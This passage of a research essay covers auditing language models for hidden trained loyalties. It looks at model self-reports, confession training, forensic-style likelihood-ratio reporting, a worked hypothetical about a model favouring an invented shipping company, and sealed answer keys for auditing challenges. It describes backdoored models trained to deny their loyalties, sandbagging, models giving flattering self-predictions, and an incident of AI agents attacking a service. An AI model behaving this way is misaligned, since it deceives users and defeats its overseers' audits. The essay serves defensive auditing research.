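A loyalty is a trained tendency, so experiments on trained tendencies are closer to an audit than experiments with injected thoughts are. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing risky gambles or writing insecure code. The training data never described the behaviour, but the models often described it correctly when asked about themselves. Some could tell that they had a backdoor even when its trigger was absent, though by default they couldn't say what the trigger was.

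Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, reproduced three of these settings in open models. They counted the share of answers that described the trained behaviour correctly:

| Trained behaviour | Correct self-descriptions |
|---|---|
| Choosing risky gambles | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 85% |
| Steering the user into saying "ring" | 66% |
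| Steering the user into saying "spring" | 56% |

Getting a user to say a secret word is the closest of these to serving a hidden principal, because the model has a specific target and must not reveal it. But the questions put to the model contained strong hints. In one, it was asked which word it wanted the user to say, which presupposes that there was one, and in another it was given ten words to choose from. In a question about gambling, it was told that it had been fine-tuned to choose in a particular way.

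The researchers don't report how models without the training answer the same questions, which is what an auditor most needs to know. Another of their tests offers a rough substitute. They took the change in activations that makes a model describe itself as a risk-taker and applied it while asking about code. About 20% of the answers counted as admissions of writing insecure code. When they applied the insecure-code change while asking about risk, about 11% counted as admissions of risk-taking. These figures suggest likelihood ratios of around 4 for insecure code and 9 for risky gambles, which would make the self-reports useful evidence.

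Bozoukov and colleagues found that adding one fixed pattern to a model's activations reproduces nearly the whole effect of the training on self-descriptions. Self-reports may therefore work simply because training shifts everything the model writes towards risk, including its answer to "do you prefer risk or safety?" An auditor can use such an answer whether or not it counts as self-knowledge. But a narrow loyalty affects what the model writes only when its activation condition holds, so questions asked outside that condition may miss it.

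### Knowledge of oneself or of AI in general

An accurate self-report can also be a good guess. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) described shoppers who were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the right far more often than any other, but none gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that position had affected their choice when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their choices by applying common theories about why anyone would choose that way. If so, their explanations are no more accurate than those of an outside observer who applies the same theories.

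In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song, Lederman and colleagues tested language models for the same weakness. They were responding to *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), in which a Gemini model wrote a sentence about elephants and then correctly judged whether its temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choice is, was high or low. Song and colleagues compare this to showing someone a thermometer reading when they wake up, since anyone else could have read the thermometer too. They count a report as introspection only if an outsider couldn't do as well with the same effort or less.

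In one study, four models were asked to write factual, neutral or crazy sentences at a range of temperatures. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. Their reports were no more accurate than guessing, or than a different model's judgements of the same text.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) used a better-defined target and tested 21 open models. The researchers compared each model's answers about a sentence's grammar with the probability it assigned to that sentence. If models had special access to themselves, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a near-identical model, such as the same model trained from a different random start. The researchers found no such advantage.

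The newest and broadest evidence comes from Blandfort and Pawar in September 2026. They measured how 12 model configurations, including versions of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, behaved in nine evaluations covering things like discrimination, lying under pressure and misuse of tools. They then had each model predict in which situations it would misbehave most. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, these gave the following correlations with the model's real behaviour:

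| Prediction based on | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

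Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI in general. Frontier models showed no detectable improvement, although the confidence interval does not rule out a small one. Putting "you" in the question mainly made the answers more flattering. From a description alone, models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic AI. A model's assurance that it treats all companies alike should therefore not reassure anyone.

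These results don't contradict Betley's, because Blandfort and Pawar mostly studied tendencies that nobody had deliberately trained in. When they fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models predicted that behaviour better, but the training also changed it. *Looking Inward* (2024), an earlier study that trained models to predict themselves, found that they predicted their own short answers better than other models did, but had no such advantage in predicting their own sycophancy. Favouritism towards a company is arguably closer to sycophancy than to a short factual answer.

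The results also suggest that asking for a comparison works better than asking for an estimate. Asking which of two situations would be worse gave a correlation of 0.22, compared with 0.04 for estimating a rate directly. In a loyalty audit, the auditor should therefore ask which of two companies the model would go easier on, then ask the same about AI assistants in general and look for a difference. If the model says that any AI would go easier on the same company, it may just be repeating a common opinion of that company.

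### Training a model to confess

Developers can try to train a model to report on itself honestly instead of relying on the self-reports it gives by default. In December 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI described training a model to produce a confession as a separate output after its main answer. Training rewards the confession only for honesty and the answer only for doing the task, so admitting a fault doesn't lower the model's reward. According to the summary in *Split Personality Training* (2026), the model seldom failed to confess when it had misbehaved.

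This design is a good response to the problem that models have reasons to hide their mistakes, but it helps less when a model is unaware of what it should confess. When a model confesses that it didn't follow an instruction, the instruction and its answer are both in its context, whereas a loyalty trained into its weights is not. The rate of false confessions could also be high even if the rate of missed misbehaviour is low. And only the developer can easily run this training, which is a problem if the suspected principal is one of its executives.

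*Split Personality Training* puts the honest reporter in a small add-on that stays switched off while the model gives its normal answers. Training the reporter therefore can't erase the behaviour under investigation, which is what honesty training did in the Base64 experiment. The reporter could still report things that aren't there, so it needs testing on clean models like any other method.

### Four conditions for a credible report

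A self-report that names a principal deserves more weight the more of these conditions it meets:

1. It contains a detail that the auditor did not supply.
2. It recurs across neutral wordings and in fresh conversations.
3. The base model does not give it when asked the same questions.
4. It predicts behaviour that the auditor then confirms on new prompts.

To count as evidence, a model's report about itself should include a detail that models without a hidden loyalty rarely produce. "I serve my developer" doesn't meet this standard, and neither does any name from an earlier prompt, a prefilled answer or a document the model could read. A later model trained on press articles about Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's opinions might also name Musk without any access to its own workings.

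Li and colleagues questioned their self-report model ten times about each task and accepted a detail only if it appeared in at least half of the answers. This filters out one-off inventions well, but a recurring answer such as Qwen's "apple" would easily pass. The wording of the prompts also needs to vary, because an addition that looks helpful can lower accuracy. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), giving Llama 70B a document in favour of introspection lowered its accuracy at detecting injected concepts from 75% to 38%, whereas a Qwen model did better with the document.

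Comparison with the base model removes default answers like these, because the base model would give them too. Asking about a few company names drawn at random also helps. If a model admits to serving any company the auditor mentions, its admissions are evidence only that it tends to agree with the auditor.

A report can meet the first three conditions and still be wrong about behaviour, and only the behavioural test can rule this out. For example, if the later training data contained articles accusing the model of favouring X, the model could name X consistently and in detail, which its base model would not do, and still treat X no differently from anyone else.

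### A confession put to the test

Suppose an auditor asks a suspect model, in 40 separate conversations, whether it gives extra weight to any person's or organisation's interests. Most answers are denials, but six name Norhaven Lines, an invented shipping company. Two of those six add that the extra weight applies when a port is choosing a carrier. The auditor had not mentioned shipping or ports.

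The auditor writes new neutral questions and asks the suspect model and its base model in 100 fresh conversations each. The suspect model names Norhaven in 14 conversations and the base model in none. The base model's true rate could be as high as 3%, so the likelihood ratio is at least about 5. This is decent evidence that the later training connected Norhaven with questions about loyalty, but not yet evidence that the model helps Norhaven.

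The auditor can, however, use the report to make a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. The auditor writes 200 scenarios in which a port authority must choose between two equally good bids, one from Norhaven and one from a similar company, with the names assigned to the bids at random. Before running them, the auditor records a prediction that the suspect will choose Norhaven at least 20 percentage points more often than the base model does.

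If the base model chooses Norhaven 50% of the time and the suspect 53%, the difference is 3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −7 to +13. The predicted effect of 20 points lies well outside that range, so the prediction has failed. The confession shouldn't count as evidence that the model favours Norhaven until a revised hypothesis, perhaps with a different activation condition, passes its own test.

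If the suspect model chooses Norhaven 74% of the time, the difference is 24 points, with an interval from about 15 to 33. The auditor can then report that the model favours Norhaven in port tenders, without relying on the confession. This finding doesn't show that somebody installed the preference, and the confession adds little evidence that somebody did, because a model's reports about who trained it, and why, are even less likely to be accurate than its reports about how it behaves.

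### What is left for self-reports to do

There are strong reasons to doubt models' reports about themselves. In the broadest study so far, models' descriptions of themselves were no more accurate than their descriptions of AI in general. Most models detect an injected thought only a minority of the time, and they often make up its content. A hidden loyalty is harder to report accurately, because it is dormant most of the time and whoever installed it may have trained the model to deny it. Lamerton and Roger's models never revealed their loyalties until the auditor named the politician.

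There are reasons for hope. Models show some of these abilities without being trained to, and with the right wording they give very few false alarms. Ordinary training seems to hide part of what they can report, but a fairly simple intervention recovered much of it. Models fine-tuned into a consistent behaviour often describe it correctly, and most of the negative results concern tendencies that weren't trained in deliberately. Confession training in its current form is also less than a year old.

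For now, nobody should take a model's word for its own loyalties, but asking about them can still help an audit. A difference in confession rates between a suspect model and a set of clean ones is a useful measurement whether or not the model can introspect. Confessions can also suggest hypotheses to test, which is useful even if most of them are wrong when the alternative is a blind search. If interrogation produced 50 pairs of a principal and a condition, and 49 of them were invented, auditing all 50 would take 1,000 conversations, compared with 6.5 million for the largest blind sweep.

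This doesn't help if the right name never comes up. But Lamerton and Roger asked each model only about 90 direct questions before giving away the name, too few to rule out a model that would reveal it 3% of the time. Asking a few thousand more, in varied and neutral wordings, would take little compute.

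## How to report a detection that cannot be checked

The auditor who found the preference for Norhaven Lines has to describe it to people who can't check it either. A port, a developer and a journalist may act on the report, and most readers will remember one sentence. If that sentence is "the model is secretly loyal to Norhaven", the auditor has claimed something they didn't test with the port tenders.

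### A scale of claims

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Can a behavioural audit reach it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor saw an anomaly | The transcript, the exact prompt and the number of attempts | Yes |
| The model differs from its base model | The same prompts put to both models, and a difference too large for chance | Yes, if the auditor can query the base model |
| The model favours X | A name swap against several matched controls, and a swap between ordinary companies to measure normal variation | Yes |
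| The favouritism holds on fresh prompts | A dated hypothesis and one run on unused scenarios | Yes |
| X is the best-supported candidate | The same test for every name on a stated list, a correction for the length of the list, and a comparison with X's closest rivals | Yes, but only among the names on the list |
| Somebody installed X as the principal | Evidence of what the trainers intended, such as development records or an answer key | No |

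An auditor can sometimes skip a row. For example, a hospital without access to the base model can still confirm on fresh prompts that a model favours X, but it must report that the preference may predate the training it suspects.

The phrase "best-supported candidate" also needs care, because the best of 40 candidates can still be weakly supported. In the earlier example where only one of 40 names passed the test, that name had only an 18% chance of being the principal. The report should therefore include the runner-up's result and how likely it is that the true principal was never on the list.

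The easiest mistake is to prove one claim thoroughly and then report a stronger one. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI), in its 2015 guideline on evaluative reporting, describes, for example, a suspect with a victim's DNA on his hands who says it came from ordinary social contact. The laboratory can show with near certainty whose DNA it is, but nobody disputes that. The court wants to know how the DNA got there, and reporting a huge number for the undisputed point could easily mislead it.

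The Norhaven audit has the same problem. The suspect model chose Norhaven in 74% of 200 tenders. That result is more than a billion times as likely if the model has some preference for Norhaven than if it has none, but it may be no more likely if someone installed the preference than if the model acquired it by accident.

### Strength of evidence, not probability of guilt

ENFSI's central rule is that experts report how probable their findings are under each of two competing propositions, not how probable the propositions are. Slides from NIST, the American standards agency, summarise the rule as "assessing the value of the findings, not opining on the competing propositions". The expert gives the ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, and the court combines it with everything else it knows. The Netherlands Forensic Institute has worked this way since 2010.

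The rule suits loyalty audits because readers start from very different priors. A likelihood ratio of 3 raises the probability of a hidden loyalty from 80% to 92% for a challenge model, and from 1% to 3% for a deployed model. If an auditor reports "92%", that figure depends on the challenge's 80% prior, and somebody who later applies it to a commercial product will be badly wrong.

ENFSI also publishes an example of a verbal scale. A ratio of 2 to 10 gives "weak support" for one proposition over the other, 10 to 100 "moderate", 100 to 1,000 "moderately strong", and 1,000 to 10,000 "strong", with two further steps above that. The expert calculates the ratio first and then looks up the words. After self-report fine-tuning, a confession from the Base64 model has a ratio of about 2.1, which is weak support for a hidden instruction. A confession from GPT-4.1 after the same training has a ratio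 of about 18, which is moderate support. No auditor has enough results from clean models to justify reporting "strong" support.

Vague wording is worse than a modest number. Champod, Biedermann and colleagues (2016), in *ENFSI Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science*, a primer for lawyers, note that ambiguous conclusions have contributed to miscarriages of justice. One of their examples is the statement that a footwear mark "could have come from" the suspect's shoe, which is true of many shoes. The equivalent in an audit report is "consistent with a secret loyalty", because almost any behaviour is consistent with a loyalty that is dormant most of the time.

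To calculate a likelihood ratio, the auditor needs to state an alternative hypothesis. ENFSI warns against choosing an alternative in order to make the ratio large. For a loyalty audit, "the model has no preferences" is usually too easy to beat. A fairer alternative is "the model has had ordinary further training and nobody gave it a loyalty".

The auditor should also estimate the probabilities before running the test, which ENFSI calls pre-assessment. Suppose the Norhaven auditor expects a loyal model to pass the tender test 70% of the time and a clean one 5% of the time. A pass then has a ratio of 14, and a failure has a ratio of about 0.32, so a failure is roughly three times as probable if the model is clean. The auditor has to publish either result. SWGDAM (2025), which writes guidance for American DNA laboratories, likewise requires them to report the ratio whichever hypothesis it supports.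 If both hypotheses predict nearly the same answer, as when the auditor simply asks the model about hidden loyalties, pre-assessment shows that the test isn't worth running.

These estimates need some basis. If the true rate for clean models is 10% instead of 5%, the ratio falls from 14 to 7, and the verdict drops from moderate to weak. ENFSI accepts probabilities based on experience if the expert can justify them, and recommends checking how much the ratio changes under other plausible values. Critics think this is too permissive. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, cite a test in which handwriting examiners estimated how common certain features were and were off by 20 percentage points on average. An error of that size would raise the 5% to 25% and lower the ratio to 2.8. Loyalty auditors have far less experience than handwriting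 examiners, so they should measure the rate by running the test on clean models.

An auditor who can't do that can still publish an investigative report, which offers possible explanations for the findings. ENFSI distinguishes this from an evaluative report, which weighs the findings against two propositions, and UK government guidance makes the same distinction. The July participant's account would be a respectable investigative report if it were labelled as one.

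### The objection that readers misread the scale

Careful reporting fails if readers misunderstand the result, and there is good evidence that they do. Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers on how people without special training interpret likelihood ratios. One common error is the weak-evidence effect, in which people take "weak support" for a proposition as evidence against it. In one experiment, 64% of participants did this when they saw only the words. The share fell to 32% when participants saw the whole scale, and to 13% when they saw a number instead of words.

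Readers also give strong evidence too little weight. People who were told that the likelihood ratio was a million often changed their minds as if it were less than ten. Explaining the ratio hardly helped. In a study with videoed testimony, 17% of people who received no explanation treated the ratio as the odds that the proposition was true, compared with 13% of those who received one. This error, called the prosecutor's fallacy, is the dangerous one for an audit. A reader who takes a ratio of 14 to mean "14 to 1 that the model is loyal" concludes that the probability of loyalty is 93%, but for a deployed model with a prior of 1%, it is 12%.

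The objection is strong, but it doesn't show that auditors should state the probability of a loyalty instead. To do that, they would have to choose a prior, and a reader who disagreed with it could not easily remove it. The evidence does favour numbers over words, at least for weak findings, which are what auditors mostly have. So the auditor should print the number, name the alternative, and work out the result for two or three priors, for example: "This result is about 14 times as probable if the model favours Norhaven because of a loyalty as it would be if the model were clean. It would raise a prior of 1% to 12%, and a prior of 50% to 93%."

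That wording may not work well either. In one of the reviewed experiments, people committed the prosecutor's fallacy at about the same rate whether or not they also received a chart for converting priors. Morrison and colleagues conclude that existing research doesn't show which format is best, and none of it concerned AI audits. But if the report includes the inputs, someone else can at least correct a misreading.

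### What the report has to disclose

*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that every study of a medical diagnostic test's accuracy should report. Several apply directly to behavioural audits. Researchers must say whether they fixed the threshold for a positive result in advance or chose it while exploring, what the people reading the test already knew about the patient, and how they handled unclear results. They must also state a hypothesis, because without one it is easy to interpret the results generously.

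STARD can't cover a single unverified detection, however. It requires a comparison of the test results with a reference standard, which is medicine's answer key. It is the right model for studies that run an audit method on model organisms and clean models. ENFSI's guideline is the better model for a report on one suspect. An audit report without an answer key should disclose at least the following:

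- What access the auditor had and for how long, and everything anyone told them beforehand, including other people's audits of the same model.
- Every candidate name, activation condition and scenario they tried, including those that led nowhere, with the exploratory work marked as such.
- The number of answers for each name and scenario, the confidence intervals, and the number of refusals and unclear answers.
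- The base model's results on the same prompts, or a statement that there are none.
- The scoring rule, who or what applied it, whether the scorer could see the names, and how often a person checking the scores disagreed.
- Complete transcripts of any interrogation, with the questions and any words the auditor wrote on the model's behalf.
- The rival explanations that the audit did not exclude.
- The result that would make the auditor withdraw the claim.

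The last item is the most likely to be left out. For Norhaven, it could read: "This claim fails if a clean model with similar training prefers Norhaven by 15 points or more, or if the difference falls below 10 points in a new set of 200 tenders." If auditors have found an activation condition that makes a model encourage violence, they should withhold it from the public version but still give it to the developer and to other auditors.

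Lamerton and Roger do much of this well. They publish the scorer's instructions and warn that scoring errors make their activation rates slightly too high. They also print intervals beside the rates that show the loyalty is present, but not beside many of the detection rates from their audits. A checklist won't make everyone this careful. The first version of STARD, from 2003, improved reporting by an average of only 1.4 items. *STARD 2015* followed it, with 30 items. In *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines*, a review of 74 studies of bedside ultrasound, the average study reported 19.7 of them.

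AI companies and outside evaluators have no common reporting standard yet, but some of their 2026 reports are careful about the limits of their findings. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Its report gives the dates its staff spent at OpenAI. They planned one two-day visit but returned twice. They returned the second time because OpenAI had offered a fuller set of transcripts, partly in response to METR's note in an earlier report that its data were incomplete.

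In a revision note to a 2026 risk report, Anthropic clarified that it had tried to defeat one key component of a monitoring system, not the whole system. Loyalty auditors who test a model only on port tenders face the same temptation to overstate what they tested, by writing about "the model" in general. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its published account of the model's tests, Anthropic corrected its description of an outside evaluator's findings to match the latest version of that evaluator's report. Unconfirmed findings can change, so anyone who repeats one should give the date of the version they read.

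Sometimes the best wording is a plain admission of uncertainty. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a feature inside a model that seemed related to its planted objective. They wrote that they were "unsure" whether the feature would have helped an auditing team, because they had not run an auditing game.

### The July audit, rewritten

The left column below paraphrases sentences from the participant's account of sl-organism-a-7b. The letters stand for numbers that the participant did not publish.

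| Original claim | Rewritten claim | Why the verb changes |
|---|---|---|
| The organisers had trained the model to hold a hidden loyalty. | The model may contain a hidden loyalty. | "Had trained" assumes the answer. Alamerton wrote only "may contain". |
| The model evaded every direct question. | The model denied having a hidden loyalty in all *n* answers. | Only a model with something to hide can evade. |
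| It attempted to downplay software vulnerabilities. | It rated the vulnerability below the reference rating in *a* of *n* answers. | "Attempted" describes an intention, which the auditor did not observe. |
| It showed a clear bias towards the target. | It recommended lenient treatment for the target in *a* of *n* answers and for the control in *b* of *n*. The difference is *d* points, with a 95% interval from *l* to *u*. | Readers can count recommendations. "Showed a bias" presents an inference as an observation. |
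| It rationalised the target's market concentration. | It gave reasons for accepting the target's market share in *a* of *n* answers, and the control's in *b* of *n*. | To rationalise is to give reasons other than the real ones. The auditor saw only the reasons given. |
| Direct questioning does not reveal hidden loyalties. | The audit cannot show whether direct questioning failed, because the model may have no loyalty to reveal. | "Does not reveal" turns one unverified case into a general rule. |

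The new version also needs sentences that the original lacks, such as "The auditor did not run these scenarios on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the preference may predate the suspicious training" and "The auditor will withdraw the claim of favouritism if the difference disappears on new scenarios."

The rewritten report is easier to use than the original, though it is duller and the participant might reasonably feel that it hides an interesting result. A second auditor can rerun *n* scenarios and compare the difference, but can't reproduce "a clear bias". The published evidence supports only the claim that the participant saw an anomaly. The participant could claim that the model favours the target if the report also included the missing numbers, several matched controls and a measure of normal variation.

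### Naming a suspect

The participant's target is still unnamed, so readers can't repeat the test, and a customer of the target's rivals can't allow for the bias. In a report on a deployed model, leaving out the name could do real harm. If a port keeps using a model that favours Norhaven, it may award contracts to the wrong company for years.

A false accusation also does lasting damage, and even a correct identification can be unfair, because the principal of a secret loyalty may not know that it exists. An admirer could install it, or an employee hoping to please the boss, or an enemy who wants it discovered to embarrass the supposed beneficiary. Lamerton and Roger, for example, chose Emmanuel Macron as the principal for an experimental model. Their paper calls him "A", but they name him in an online summary. Somebody who found the model without knowing it was an experiment could correctly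 identify Macron as the principal and still leave readers with the false idea that he was involved.

Much of the conflict disappears if the auditor separates the question of which company a model favours from the question of who is responsible. The auditor can write "In port tenders, this model chose Norhaven 24 points more often than its base model did" without accusing anyone. Once the auditor has confirmed the preference on fresh prompts, publishing that sentence is usually right, because users need the information. To claim that Norhaven is the model's principal, the auditor needs evidence from outside the model's behaviour. Willison handled this well when he wrote about Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's opinions. He named Musk, since anyone could see the searches, and said he thought the behaviour was probably unintended.

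An auditor should publish less about a finding that is still unconfirmed. The auditor can warn users that the model seems to treat bidders unequally and that they shouldn't rely on it for tenders, without saying whom it favours. The auditor can also tell the developer the name privately and set a date for publication, as security researchers do with software flaws. If the suspect is the developer or one of its executives, the auditor should go to a regulator or another auditing team instead. The auditor should let the named company reply before publication and should get legal advice, because defamation law varies between countries.

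Withholding an unverified detection becomes harder to justify as the stakes rise. If a model advises a ministry on arms purchases, even a modest likelihood ratio justifies an urgent private warning to the ministry. It still doesn't justify a public accusation, because the ministry can stop using the model without one.

### Making later checking possible

Challenge organisers can spare auditors much of this trouble by publishing a sealed answer key along with their models, as the July organisers could have done. The organiser writes down the key, adds a long random string, and runs both through a hash function, a standard procedure that turns any text into a short fingerprint (64 characters for SHA-256). The organiser publishes the fingerprint at the start of the challenge and releases the key and the random string at the end. Anyone can then recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the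 key hasn't changed.

Finding a second key with the same fingerprint is practically impossible, so the organiser can't quietly change the answer after reading the submissions. The random string stops participants from working out the key from its fingerprint. Without it, a participant who knew the key's format could compute the fingerprint for every combination of 40 principals and 325 conditions in under a second and see which one matched.

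A sealed key proves only that the text is unchanged. The organiser could have written a false key, published several fingerprints in different places and later opened the convenient one, or never opened the key at all. The organiser can reduce these risks by publishing one fingerprint in one public place, announcing the release date, and leaving a copy with somebody independent. The key should contain the intended loyalty, the measured behaviour, and a fingerprint of the model's weights to identify which model it describes.

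An auditor who suspects Norhaven but isn't ready to say so can use the same method, publishing the fingerprint of a dated statement that names it. This establishes when the auditor suspected Norhaven and keeps the name from influencing a second team.

The organiser should also include clean models among the organisms and describe them all in the same words, ideally flipping a coin to decide whether each model is loyal. If the organiser announces that exactly five of ten models are loyal, a participant who has found five can clear the rest without testing them. Some clean models should have had ordinary further training, and a few should have a harmless preference for some company, because mistaking such a preference for loyalty is the error auditors most need to avoid. Ten clean models are too few to estimate the false-positive rate precisely, since an auditor who flags none of them could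 still have a rate of up to 26%. Adding participants doesn't solve this, because they all test the same ten models.

Finally, organisers can ask participants for probabilities instead of verdicts and mark them with the Brier score. For each model, this takes the stated probability of a loyalty, subtracts 1 if the model is loyal or 0 if it is clean, and squares the result. The score is the average over *N* models:

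Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is the outcome, 1 or 0. Lower is better. Perfect certainty about the right answers gives 0, and saying 50% every time gives 0.25.

In the first phase of the AI Security Institute's sandbagging game, the auditors gave the benign model Baobab a 92% probability of sandbagging, for a squared error of 0.92², or 0.846. The average squared error across all five models was 0.63, which improved to 0.45 after the second phase. Both averages are much worse than the 0.25 the auditors would have scored by answering 50% throughout.

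The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards honest reporting. A participant who believes there is a 70% chance of a loyalty expects a score of 0.21 by reporting 70%, and 0.30 by claiming to be certain. Reporting a probability here doesn't conflict with ENFSI's rule, because it goes to an organiser who knows the truth and will use it to score the participant. The public report can still give the likelihood ratio. If the participant submits both the probability and the likelihood ratio, the organiser can tell whether a poor score came from a bad test or a bad prior.
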